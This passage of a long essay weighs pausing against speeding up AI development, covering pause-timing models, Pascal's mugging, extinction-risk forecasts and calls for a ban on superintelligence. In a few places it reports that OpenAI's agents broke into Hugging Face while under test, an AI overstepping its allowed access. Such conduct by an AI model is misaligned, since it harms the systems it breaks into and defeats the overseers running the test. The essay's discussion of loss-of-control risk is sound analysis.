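Environmental economists had the same argument in the 1980s. Oil companies have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea, so they learn by starting to develop the site. But biologists can look for medicinal plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann thought the forest was usually the better comparison when the uncertainty was about environmental damage, though they said this was an empirical question.

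AI resembles both cases. Teachers probably can't find out how chatbots affect homework until pupils use them, but before a developer releases a system, researchers can test whether it will help someone make a weapon. The break-in at Hugging Face falls somewhere in between. OpenAI learned something important from a test, before any customer was involved, but it had to build and run the agents first. A pause in training would give researchers more time with the systems they already have, but the most dangerous behaviour may appear only in stronger ones.

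Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, account for learning both from using a technology and from the passage of time. They recommend a cap on how far a company may expand a technology in each period, which the regulator keeps revising as evidence arrives. Going slower now preserves the option of stopping later, but it loses some of the benefits if the technology turns out to be safe. Their regulator can't see everything the company knows or wants, and they look for the rule that performs best in the worst case, so their result does not rest on expected value alone. The result is useful mainly as a reminder that there are many options between full speed and a halt.

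Extra time can also help if researchers use it to make later systems safer, even if it doesn't reveal whether a system is dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out when an extra month of safety research is worthwhile. People gain whatever protection the research provides against later models, but they spend another month exposed to the present one. If the research achieves nothing, a pause only raises the total risk.

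Gan illustrates this with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In it, companies working at full speed take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to building AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of control. A month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of the danger still to come. Stopping for a month is worthwhile until about month 16. By then the existing model is dangerous enough that waiting is itself very risky, and there isn't much development left for the research to make safer.

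In this scenario, a year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. That drop isn't evidence for pausing, because the 40% is the AI Futures Project's own judgement of what independent safety assessments and a government cap on risk would achieve. Gan treated it as the effect of a year's pause and calculated the 8% from it.

Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Amodei argues that current models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. He may well be right, but a regulator needs a numerical estimate of that protection. Suppose a government promised to keep the risk below about 5% a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. In the scenario, no rule would let it keep both promises if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed.

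### When to stop waiting

Someone who wants to slow AI down for these reasons, unlike a safetyist, should be able to say what level of risk would change her mind. In the example of the AI system, she would release it at once if the chance of the bad case fell below 0.5%, because the delay from even perfect tests would then do more harm than the tests prevented.

Wanting to slow AI down is therefore no evidence of safetyism, or even of ordinary risk aversion, but that doesn't make slowing it down right. The 5% chance of disaster, the loss of 1,000 and the loss of 5 from waiting are invented numbers. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand, or the loss from waiting at ten times as much, can conclude from the same formula that the company should release its system today.

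## When does the same arithmetic favour speed?

In 2003 Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth more than ten million years of delay, because he counted everyone who might ever live. Counting only the people alive today gives a very different answer.

### Counting only people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose that advanced AI would end most deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, but might kill everyone instead. A year's delay would then mean that about 0.75% of the people now alive die before the cures arrive, while cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would save 1% of them on average. By this count, delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.75 percentage points a year, or one point every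 sixteen months.

This simplified calculation assumes that AI would stop most deaths as soon as it arrived, although new treatments need trials and factories. If AI prevented only a third of deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by just 0.25 points.

The calculation does not always favour speed. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% should accept a year's delay if it would remove a twenty-fifth of that risk, while someone who puts the chance at 1% should accept the delay only if it would remove three-quarters of the risk. Two people with the same values and attitude to risk can therefore disagree about a pause because one thinks catastrophe is more likely.

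Companies and governments may also be more willing to gamble than humanity should be. Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### Bostrom's best date

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some writers have made.

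His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching now with a chance x of killing everyone gives them (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

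The 97% is not a recommendation, since it leaves out the possibility of waiting for a safer launch. In the next model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining danger each year, while people go on dying. Some of the best delays are:

| Danger removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
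| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If research is fast, a short delay is enough to remove most of the danger, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

Bostrom then discounts the future at 3% a year and assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good and that people are somewhat reluctant to gamble with the years they already have. The general pattern stays the same. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice under these assumptions is to wait about eight years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

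One assumption makes these models favour shorter delays than they should. To give people 40 years of remaining life, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them die each year. That is more than three times the actual death rate, because most people alive today are young enough to live for decades more. The difference matters a great deal for short delays. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, his formula gives a delay of eight months at a 2.5% death rate and more than eleven years at 0.75%. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people's death rate rises as they age, but eight months is much too short.

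### A pause at the end

Bostrom's advice on pausing depends on when safety research is most productive. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still apply. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their research. He therefore assumes rapid progress at that point, with the danger falling at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that.

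If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives ranges from zero to about sixteen months across the eight scenarios he tries. Hurrying beforehand can even make sense, because researchers then reach the productive stage sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom differs from Andreessen in wanting people to be ready to pause when a pause would do the most good. But a late pause may be the hardest kind to arrange. A leading company could slow down until its rivals caught up, but Bostrom says any lead is now only a few months. He worries that a government moratorium could become permanent, push the work into military programmes, or lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended, if faster chips and better algorithms had accumulated in the meantime. He doesn't endorse any particular policy.

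The burst of progress also depends on researchers being able to study a powerful system without losing control of it. OpenAI was only testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. If that could happen with a much more capable system, much of the danger would come before the late pause could help.

### What the calculation leaves out

Zvi, in *AI #156 Part 2*, called Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "a very bad paper" and highly disappointing. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly favouring a rush, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy" but predicted that people would use the paper's slogan and surgery metaphor to promote acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view all things considered,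 but he thinks it may be part of a sensible view and so is worth examining separately.

That is a reasonable way to study ethics, but even existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. Bostrom considers a grandmother who would accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. He answers that her grandchildren may want an earlier launch for her sake, so such concerns may roughly cancel out. His answer doesn't cover someone who wants humanity to continue after she is gone. She could rationally refuse a large risk of extinction even if taking it would lengthen her own life expectancy.

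The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome. If a company or a dictator used obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else permanently, many people might be worse off than if they had died, and a higher chance of that would justify a longer wait. A treatment for ageing that scientists could develop without superintelligence would also justify waiting longer. Bostrom agrees that if most people now alive could expect to live for another century, it would be reasonable for them to wait much longer for a safe launch. He doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, though few things would change his answer more.

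### The case for acceleration from within effective altruism

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has argued for faster AI development from within effective altruism. He later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work throughout the economy. He gives a lot of weight to people alive today, whom AI could help by speeding up medical research, and thinks effective altruists are too quick to discount this benefit in favour of the very long run.

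Barnett has said he probably wouldn't accept a 40-percentage-point rise in the chance of human extinction in exchange for a cure for ageing, though the trade would be acceptable under Bostrom's now-or-never model. Barnett favours speed mostly because he thinks the real choice is much less dangerous than that.

He doubts that any single AI will become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs whose goals differ from ours to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, much as very clever humans would. He also expects alignment to be fairly easy, partly because GPT-4 seemed to him more ethical and law-abiding than many people. He thinks people could oversee an AI slightly cleverer than themselves, since judging an action is usually easier than producing one, and then use that AI to help oversee a cleverer one, and so on.

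The evidence for that last step is mixed. OpenAI researchers tried this kind of chain in 2023, with weak models supervising slightly stronger ones. It helped with chess puzzles but not with the reward models used to train chatbots. The break-in at Hugging Face also counts against his expectation that AIs will pursue their goals lawfully.

Barnett also considers the possibility of happy AIs replacing humanity. He argues that a strict utilitarian might even welcome faster AI, because it would create a very large population of happy minds sooner. This argument matters less to the many effective altruists who aren't strict utilitarians, or who care about what those minds would value and do. Even a strict utilitarian could use Bostrom's 2003 reasoning to justify a delay that made this future slightly better.

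Barnett thinks societies usually regulate new technologies too heavily, and that campaigning for more AI rules will therefore probably make the problem worse. Critics reply that research on engineered viruses has too few rules. Societies may well regulate nuclear power too heavily and engineered viruses too lightly, in which case the record of other technologies is a poor guide to AI.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

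In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming much richer. Suppose that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10%, with a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that is an expected loss of about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should go ahead with another year of AI.

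As people get richer, though, they value a year of life at a growing multiple of their consumption. When the multiple reaches ten, the expected loss equals the gain, and they should stop.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called γ. If someone's consumption doubles, the value to them of one more dollar falls by half when γ is 1, and by three-quarters when γ is 2. With γ at 1, people should use AI for 40 years, when they would be 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If AI carried a 2% yearly risk instead of 1%, the expected loss would be 12% in the first year, and they should never start.

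Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off. In a second model, he instead works out the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to raise growth from 2% a year to 10%. He also asks what happens if AI halves the death rate as well, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | Largest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Largest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
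|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk depends heavily on γ, which also measures how averse people are to gambling with their consumption. With γ at 3, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of no more than 2.6%, because there is a limit to how much good money can do anyone. But if AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk is almost the same with γ at 2 or 3, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. In this model, whether AI will cure diseases therefore matters more than whether someone is fairly or very cautious.

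Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy a long future that people could have had without AI. If AI does lengthen lives, Jones finds that the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because so many future people would live longer. This result supports speed only if the choice is between AI now and no AI ever. If waiting is possible, a society that cares this much about future people has strong reason to wait for a safer system.

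Jones acknowledges that delay or spending on safety might lower the risk. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends Jones's model to allow for pauses. After later correcting an error in his code, Houlden found that pausing is best in some cases. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than Jones's table implies.

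### When science creates the danger

Matt Clancy, the first leader of Coefficient Giving's growth fund, asked a similar question about science as a whole. Faster science makes people healthier and richer, but it could also enable someone to start an engineered pandemic sooner. In a 2023 report, he compared the benefits people would lose if science stopped for a year with the danger they would postpone. He took his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament in which specialists were much more worried than superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

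He found that the benefits of science outweighed the harm under either group's forecasts of deaths. The result was less secure when he included extinction, because someone who agreed with the specialists and placed a very high value on the distant future could reach the opposite conclusion. Nobody can check forecasts of events as rare as extinction against a track record, so his estimate supports ordinary research better than it supports any particular technology that might end humanity.

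### Risk aversion can count against preventing extinction

In a 2022 working paper, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued that people who dislike risk more can have less reason to want to prevent human extinction. He used Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice, in which a cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. The worst outcome for the far future may be millions of years of human misery rather than extinction.

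Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 65% chance of a wonderful future worth 100 and a 35% chance of a terrible one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 100 = 30, so a risk-neutral person wants humanity to survive. A more cautious person might square the probability of the good outcome, giving it a weight of about 0.42 and the bad outcome the remaining 0.58. For her, survival is worth about −15, so extinction looks better.

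The result depends on how likely a terrible future is. In this example, the same cautious person would want humanity to survive if the chance of a good future were above about 71%. Many people would say that any theory that favours extinction must be wrong, either in how it treats risk or in how it adds up happiness and misery over millions of years. Pettigrew leaves open which assumption to reject. His argument isn't a case for building AI faster, because a badly designed AI might bring about the miserable future. But it makes it harder to explain the wish to prevent extinction as simple dislike of risk.

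### Could safety work make the eventual disaster worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give a different reason to doubt that caution always helps. Suppose AI is bound to cause a disaster eventually, and the damage will be greater if the system is more powerful at the time. A safeguard that only postpones the disaster gives the system longer to become powerful, and so increases the expected damage.

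For example, if a failure this year would kill 10,000 people and the toll doubles each year, a safeguard that delays the failure by five years raises the toll to 320,000. Installing the safeguard would reduce the expected number of deaths only if it had more than about a 97% chance of preventing the failure for good.

The obvious reply is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because safeguards rely on fallible people and equipment, and the last fraction of reliability is the hardest to achieve. They think two other replies, that people could learn from early failures or limit the damage from later ones, face similar difficulties.

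The argument is most convincing against a safeguard that hides a fault long enough for a company to build and sell something stronger. It is much weaker against safety work in general. If a company finds a fault through testing and decides not to build the next model, the system that eventually fails will be less powerful than it would have been. And once a failure would kill everyone, postponing it no longer makes it worse, but does give people more years to live. The argument also assumes that failure is certain, which few AI safety researchers accept. Even someone who accepts it has no reason to want stronger systems sooner, since their failures would kill the most people.

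## Do enormous stakes make safety override everything else?

Unlike a strict safetyist, someone who thinks in expected values should always be able to name a benefit large enough to justify a risk. But if the future is valuable enough, this difference may not matter in practice. By Bostrom's 2003 reckoning, even a tiny cut in extinction risk would justify a ten-year pause in AI. Someone who accepts that will give up nearly any ordinary benefit for nearly any cut in that risk.

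If the future might be infinitely valuable, even the theoretical difference disappears. The smallest chance of losing it then outweighs every finite benefit. Someone who reasons this way refuses every gamble that adds to the risk of extinction, and so violates the continuity axiom as a safetyist does.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to give Pascal extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he can and will do so. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days in exchange for one, and he hands over the wallet.

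Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. He presented it as a puzzle about expected value and didn't advise anyone to pay the mugger.

Pascal could have answered that larger promises are less believable, as he does earlier in the dialogue when the mugger offers to return 2,000 times the money in the wallet. If Pascal's confidence always fell faster than the promise grew, no promise could tempt him. But it is hard to explain why a promise of a thousand times as many happy days should always be more than a thousand times less likely to be true.

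Philosophers call a willingness to accept such bets "fanaticism". Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines a fanatic as someone who believes that a chance of a large enough prize, however tiny the chance, is always better than a modest good for certain. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research that will almost certainly fail but might make a vast number of happy lives possible. If the research has a one in a trillion chance of success, a fanatic will choose it once it promises more than a trillion lives, even though she will almost certainly let someone die without achieving anything.

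People commonly try to avoid this conclusion in two ways. One is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. But the chance of being killed on a short car journey is usually lower than that, so someone who applied this rule to each journey separately would never fasten her seat belt. The other is to cap how good an outcome can be. Then, if the world already contained enough happy people, saving a million more would count for almost nothing.

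Wilkinson thinks fanaticism, though odd, has fewer problems than the alternatives. One of his arguments uses a long series of gambles. For example, most people would prefer a 99% chance of saving ten lives to saving one life for certain. Each further step multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. Someone who rejects that last gamble has to say at which step a prize ten times as large stopped being worth a slightly smaller chance.

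In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger asks a stranger in a pub to buy him a pint. Without claiming magical powers, he relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect whether humanity survives. The stranger could reply that refusing might save humanity too. If she has no reason to think one chance is larger than the other, they cancel out. However large the future could be, an AI safety advocate therefore still needs a reason to expect her work to reduce the risk of extinction more than it increases it.

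### Dylan Matthews and the rounding error

In the summer of 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference at Google. His Vox report, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), praised the movement's work on poverty and factory farming but complained that it was becoming preoccupied with AI. Several people at the conference had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

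*My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes the argument Matthews commonly heard, that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk was worth more than fighting poverty because 10^52 people might live in the future. Matthews objected that one could defend almost anything this way.

Matthews also objected that people were inventing the probabilities. If a $1,000 donation to MIRI cuts the risk of extinction by one in 10^17, it saves 10^35 lives on average. If it cuts the risk by one in 10^65, it saves less than a trillionth of a life. He didn't think anyone understood AI well enough to tell which figure was right.

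In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Alexander (2015) agreed that Pascal's mugging was a shaky argument, but said the AI risk movement didn't depend on it or use it very often. He also thought Matthews did not grasp how small his second number was. As an illustration, he imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado lifts him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the election, and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander put the chance of all this at about one in 10^65. Few people would say a donation to AI safety is that unlikely to help.

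Karnofsky (2016), who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met relied mainly on the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. He had rejected that argument in 2012. So Matthews was probably reporting accurately what people had told him, even if Alexander knew a better argument.

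In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss the people who worried about AI. He now works for Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, so he isn't a neutral witness, though AI has plainly become far more important than he expected in 2015. He changed his mind about AI's importance, which doesn't make the argument from infinitesimal chances any better.

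### How likely do people think a catastrophe is?

The better reply to Matthews is that the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at about 20%. In 2025 Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things would go very badly. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

AI researchers mostly give lower figures. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 of them about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% when the question mentioned AI advances in general and 10% when it mentioned humans being unable to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure shouldn't be higher than the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the mismatch still suggests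 that many of them were guessing.

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports the probability each group gave for AI causing human extinction by 2100.

| | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
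|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Superforecasters have the better record in subjects such as geopolitics. But the institute later found that they had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had, which is a reason to give their numbers less weight here.

Estimates of the risk also depend on how people combine their uncertainties. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, assumed that the estimated chance of each step towards a catastrophe could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and calculated a risk of about 1.6%. The organisers of the contest Bates entered were considering a range of 7% to 35%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because some people were estimating extinction and others any catastrophe from AI that gets out of control.

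Even the superforecasters' 0.38% risk amounts to about 31 million expected deaths among people alive today. A law that cut that risk by a tenth would prevent about three million of those expected deaths, so a government can justify taking AI risk seriously without counting 10^52 future people.

An individual donor's chance of making a difference is much smaller. Suppose the field lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point by spending $1 billion. If every dollar helps equally, a $1,000 donation lowers the risk by one in 100 million. That is similar to common estimates of the chance that one American's vote will decide a presidential election, and few people think voting is fanatical. With these invented numbers, the donation would save about 80 of the people now alive, on average. The donation would save nobody if the research achieved nothing, and could do harm if the research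 helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

Few people base all their choices on the largest expected values. Alexander wrote in 2015 that less than a third of his donations went to charities working on existential risk. He called this a "sanity-preserving exception" and admitted he couldn't justify it.

### What if the danger never passes?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value and the equal importance of future people, but denies that reducing extinction risk is worth almost any sacrifice. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he argues that someone who thinks humanity is in great danger should expect it to have a short future, and should therefore expect less benefit from saving it from any one danger.

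If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, halving this century's risk alone adds half a century to humanity's expected future, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, if humanity survives this century, it will last five centuries on average, including this one. Cutting this century's risk to 10% adds a 10% chance of those five centuries, which is worth half a century. At 2%, if humanity survives this century, it will last 50 centuries on average, and cutting this century's risk to 1% adds a 1% chance of those 50, which is also worth half a century.

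If we instead compare cuts of one percentage point, the more dangerous world gains less. The cut is worth 50 years if the risk is 2% a century, but only five if it is 20%. Bostrom's figure of ten million years for the same cut assumed a far longer future.

In the full version of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that more hopeful assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth from now is ten times as valuable as this one, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is still worth only half as much as the present century. If every century is equally valuable, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century at once is worth five-ninths of a century.

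Those who want to keep Bostrom's conclusion can argue that the danger will soon pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", when people have the power to destroy themselves but haven't learned to control it. If the 20% risk applied only to this century and then fell to 0.1% per century, cutting it by one percentage point now would be worth about 1,000 years. For the cut to be worth ten million years, the later risk would have to be about one in ten million per century. The length of the dangerous period matters less. If it lasted five centuries instead of one, the value of the cut would fall by about 60%.

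Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. One reason for AI safety advocates to hope it will is that a trustworthy superintelligence might protect people from engineered viruses, wars and other AIs for as long as it existed. But advocates who rely on this argument want superintelligence to arrive eventually, so anyone who wants to ban it forever needs another reason to expect millions of years of safety.

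If Thorstad is right, people can't use the size of the future to dismiss every other concern, and safety work would have to be judged by the same standards as medicine and poverty relief. He accepts that reducing the risk may still be valuable, and his argument doesn't change the expected number of deaths among people alive today. At a 20% risk, safety work would therefore still compare very well.

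### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who later wrote "AI as Normal Technology", object to putting probabilities of extinction into the calculation at all. They accept that people may publish such forecasts, but they think governments shouldn't base policy on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or a reliable theory. An insurer can count car accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often a huge one will happen. Nobody has a record of superintelligences escaping human control, or a theory that predicts how often they would, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor found that people in the 2022 tournament mostly speculated about AI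 as anyone else might.

A good track record in other subjects doesn't solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same except that she never goes below 1%. They calculate that, with a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Someone could therefore exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

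Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible, but selection can also work in the other direction, since people who find a technology frightening may decide not to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because, they say, those who want to restrict people's freedom have to justify the numbers they use.

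Their criticism is a good reason to distrust any policy that is worthwhile at a 5% risk but harmful at 1%, but a government still has to judge the risk. Suppose a rule would cost $80 billion and remove a tenth of whatever extinction risk there is. If we value the lives of eight billion people at just $1 million each, the rule is worth its cost when the risk is above one in 10,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk is lower than that, or as though the rule wouldn't work.

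In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk reliably. They recommend policies that would help even if the danger were negligible. Englander agreed with this approach, but thought governments should also check that their policies would help if the danger were high.

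Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government needs a better reason to forbid something than to leave people alone. They think a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious argument about when coercion is legitimate, but it would also stop a government from acting on a real danger that was hard to prove. The Wingspread version of the precautionary principle instead puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

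### Calls for a ban

Some AI safety advocates do put that burden on developers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban in the usual sense and simply asked for adequate safety measures.

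The statement is precautionary in the Wingspread sense, because silence or uncertainty would keep the prohibition in place. It isn't safetyism as written, since scientists could agree to go ahead if the evidence persuaded them. It also leaves people free to use and improve AI that falls short of superintelligence. But it doesn't specify how low the risk must be for a system to count as safe, or how many scientists make a consensus. If a determined minority could block consensus forever, developers might never be able to meet the condition. The public could also refuse its support for reasons unrelated to safety.

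Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar demand for a different reason in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with something like today's methods, and they want an international treaty to prevent that. Someone who shares their estimate can support a ban without giving weight to a vast future or being especially averse to risk. Even under Bostrom's now-or-never model, where almost any gamble is worth taking, one that was practically certain to kill everyone would not be.

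Yudkowsky also accepts other dangers to prevent this one. In a 2023 article for TIME, he wrote that countries with nuclear weapons should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. A person who held safety sacred could not accept that risk. The policy follows fairly easily from near-certainty that AI will otherwise kill everyone, but it would be a terrible policy if the true chance were 1%. So Yudkowsky and Soares need very good evidence for their estimate, and the survey results give it little support.

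Two campaigners could have different reasons for signing the same petition for a ban. If the researchers they trust most became convinced that the risk was one in a million, one campaigner would drop her demand because she had based it on a high estimate of the risk. The other would still want the ban, so only he would fit Lukianoff and Haidt's definition of a safetyist.

In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges suspects that some believers in doom are like the second campaigner. Gyges complains that they don't say what would prove them wrong, and that they haven't changed their minds even though some of their early expectations have failed. They expected that an AI in somebody's basement might rapidly improve itself until it overpowered humanity, but the most capable systems now need enormous data centres. They also expected that conveying human values to a machine would be very hard, but current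 language models understand those values fairly well.

The data centres should reduce anyone's fear of a sudden takeover from a basement. The second example is weaker, because Yudkowsky has long argued that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it. Gyges concludes that the believers don't base their position on evidence, but they may think this evidence has little to do with their main worry. They do describe a way for the ban to end, since they think people could eventually learn to build a superintelligence safely. But they owe their critics an account of which experimental results on existing AI systems would make them less afraid of the next ones. Gyges gives a comparable condition, and would worry more if AI came to need much less energy, because a system could then grow powerful quickly without a data centre.

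## Does the community take large gambles of its own?

People who fear risk in general should avoid it in their own work too. Toner thinks the AI safety community instead seeks out bets that will probably fail but would bring enormous benefits if they succeeded. Its main funders' gambles are a good test of this claim.

### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote on its website that it would support work with more than a 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. He called this "hits-based giving" because he suspected that a few enormous successes do most of the good in philanthropy. He considered a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths just as promising as one that would certainly prevent 500.

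That example favors neither safe grants nor long shots, but Karnofsky expected to fund many long shots. Philanthropists don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public, so they can back ideas that governments and investors won't. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution and is often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation.

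Suppose a funder makes 50 grants of $1 million, each with a 4% chance of doing $100 million worth of good. Each grant has an expected return of $4 million, four times its cost. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.96^50, or about 13%. A single success would return twice the $50 million spent, so the funder has about an 87% chance of coming out ahead, even though each grant is 96% likely to fail.

The 13% figure holds only if the grants succeed or fail independently. If all 50 depended on one idea with a 4% chance of being right, the expected return would still be $200 million, but the chance of achieving nothing would be 96%. Grants for AI safety fall between these two cases. They support different people and methods, but most will have done little good if advanced AI turns out to be harmless.

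It is hard to say how often the approach works. Karnofsky admitted that the famous successes he cited might reflect survivorship bias, and *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a study to find out. *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's current account of its approach, lists among the funder's hits its early grants to David Baker's protein-design laboratory, whose work helped win Baker a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. The disappointments it lists include the gene-drive grants, which haven't yet saved any lives, and a campaign for pandemic preparedness that won little of the government money it sought. We can't work out a funder's success rate from examples it chose itself, but they are reasonable evidence that it will put up with failure.

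When a grant like these fails, the main loss is usually the money. Karnofsky also advised considering how much damage a misguided project could do, which was much harder to judge for one grant.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI. In return for the grant, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and became jointly responsible, with another director, for overseeing safety and governance.

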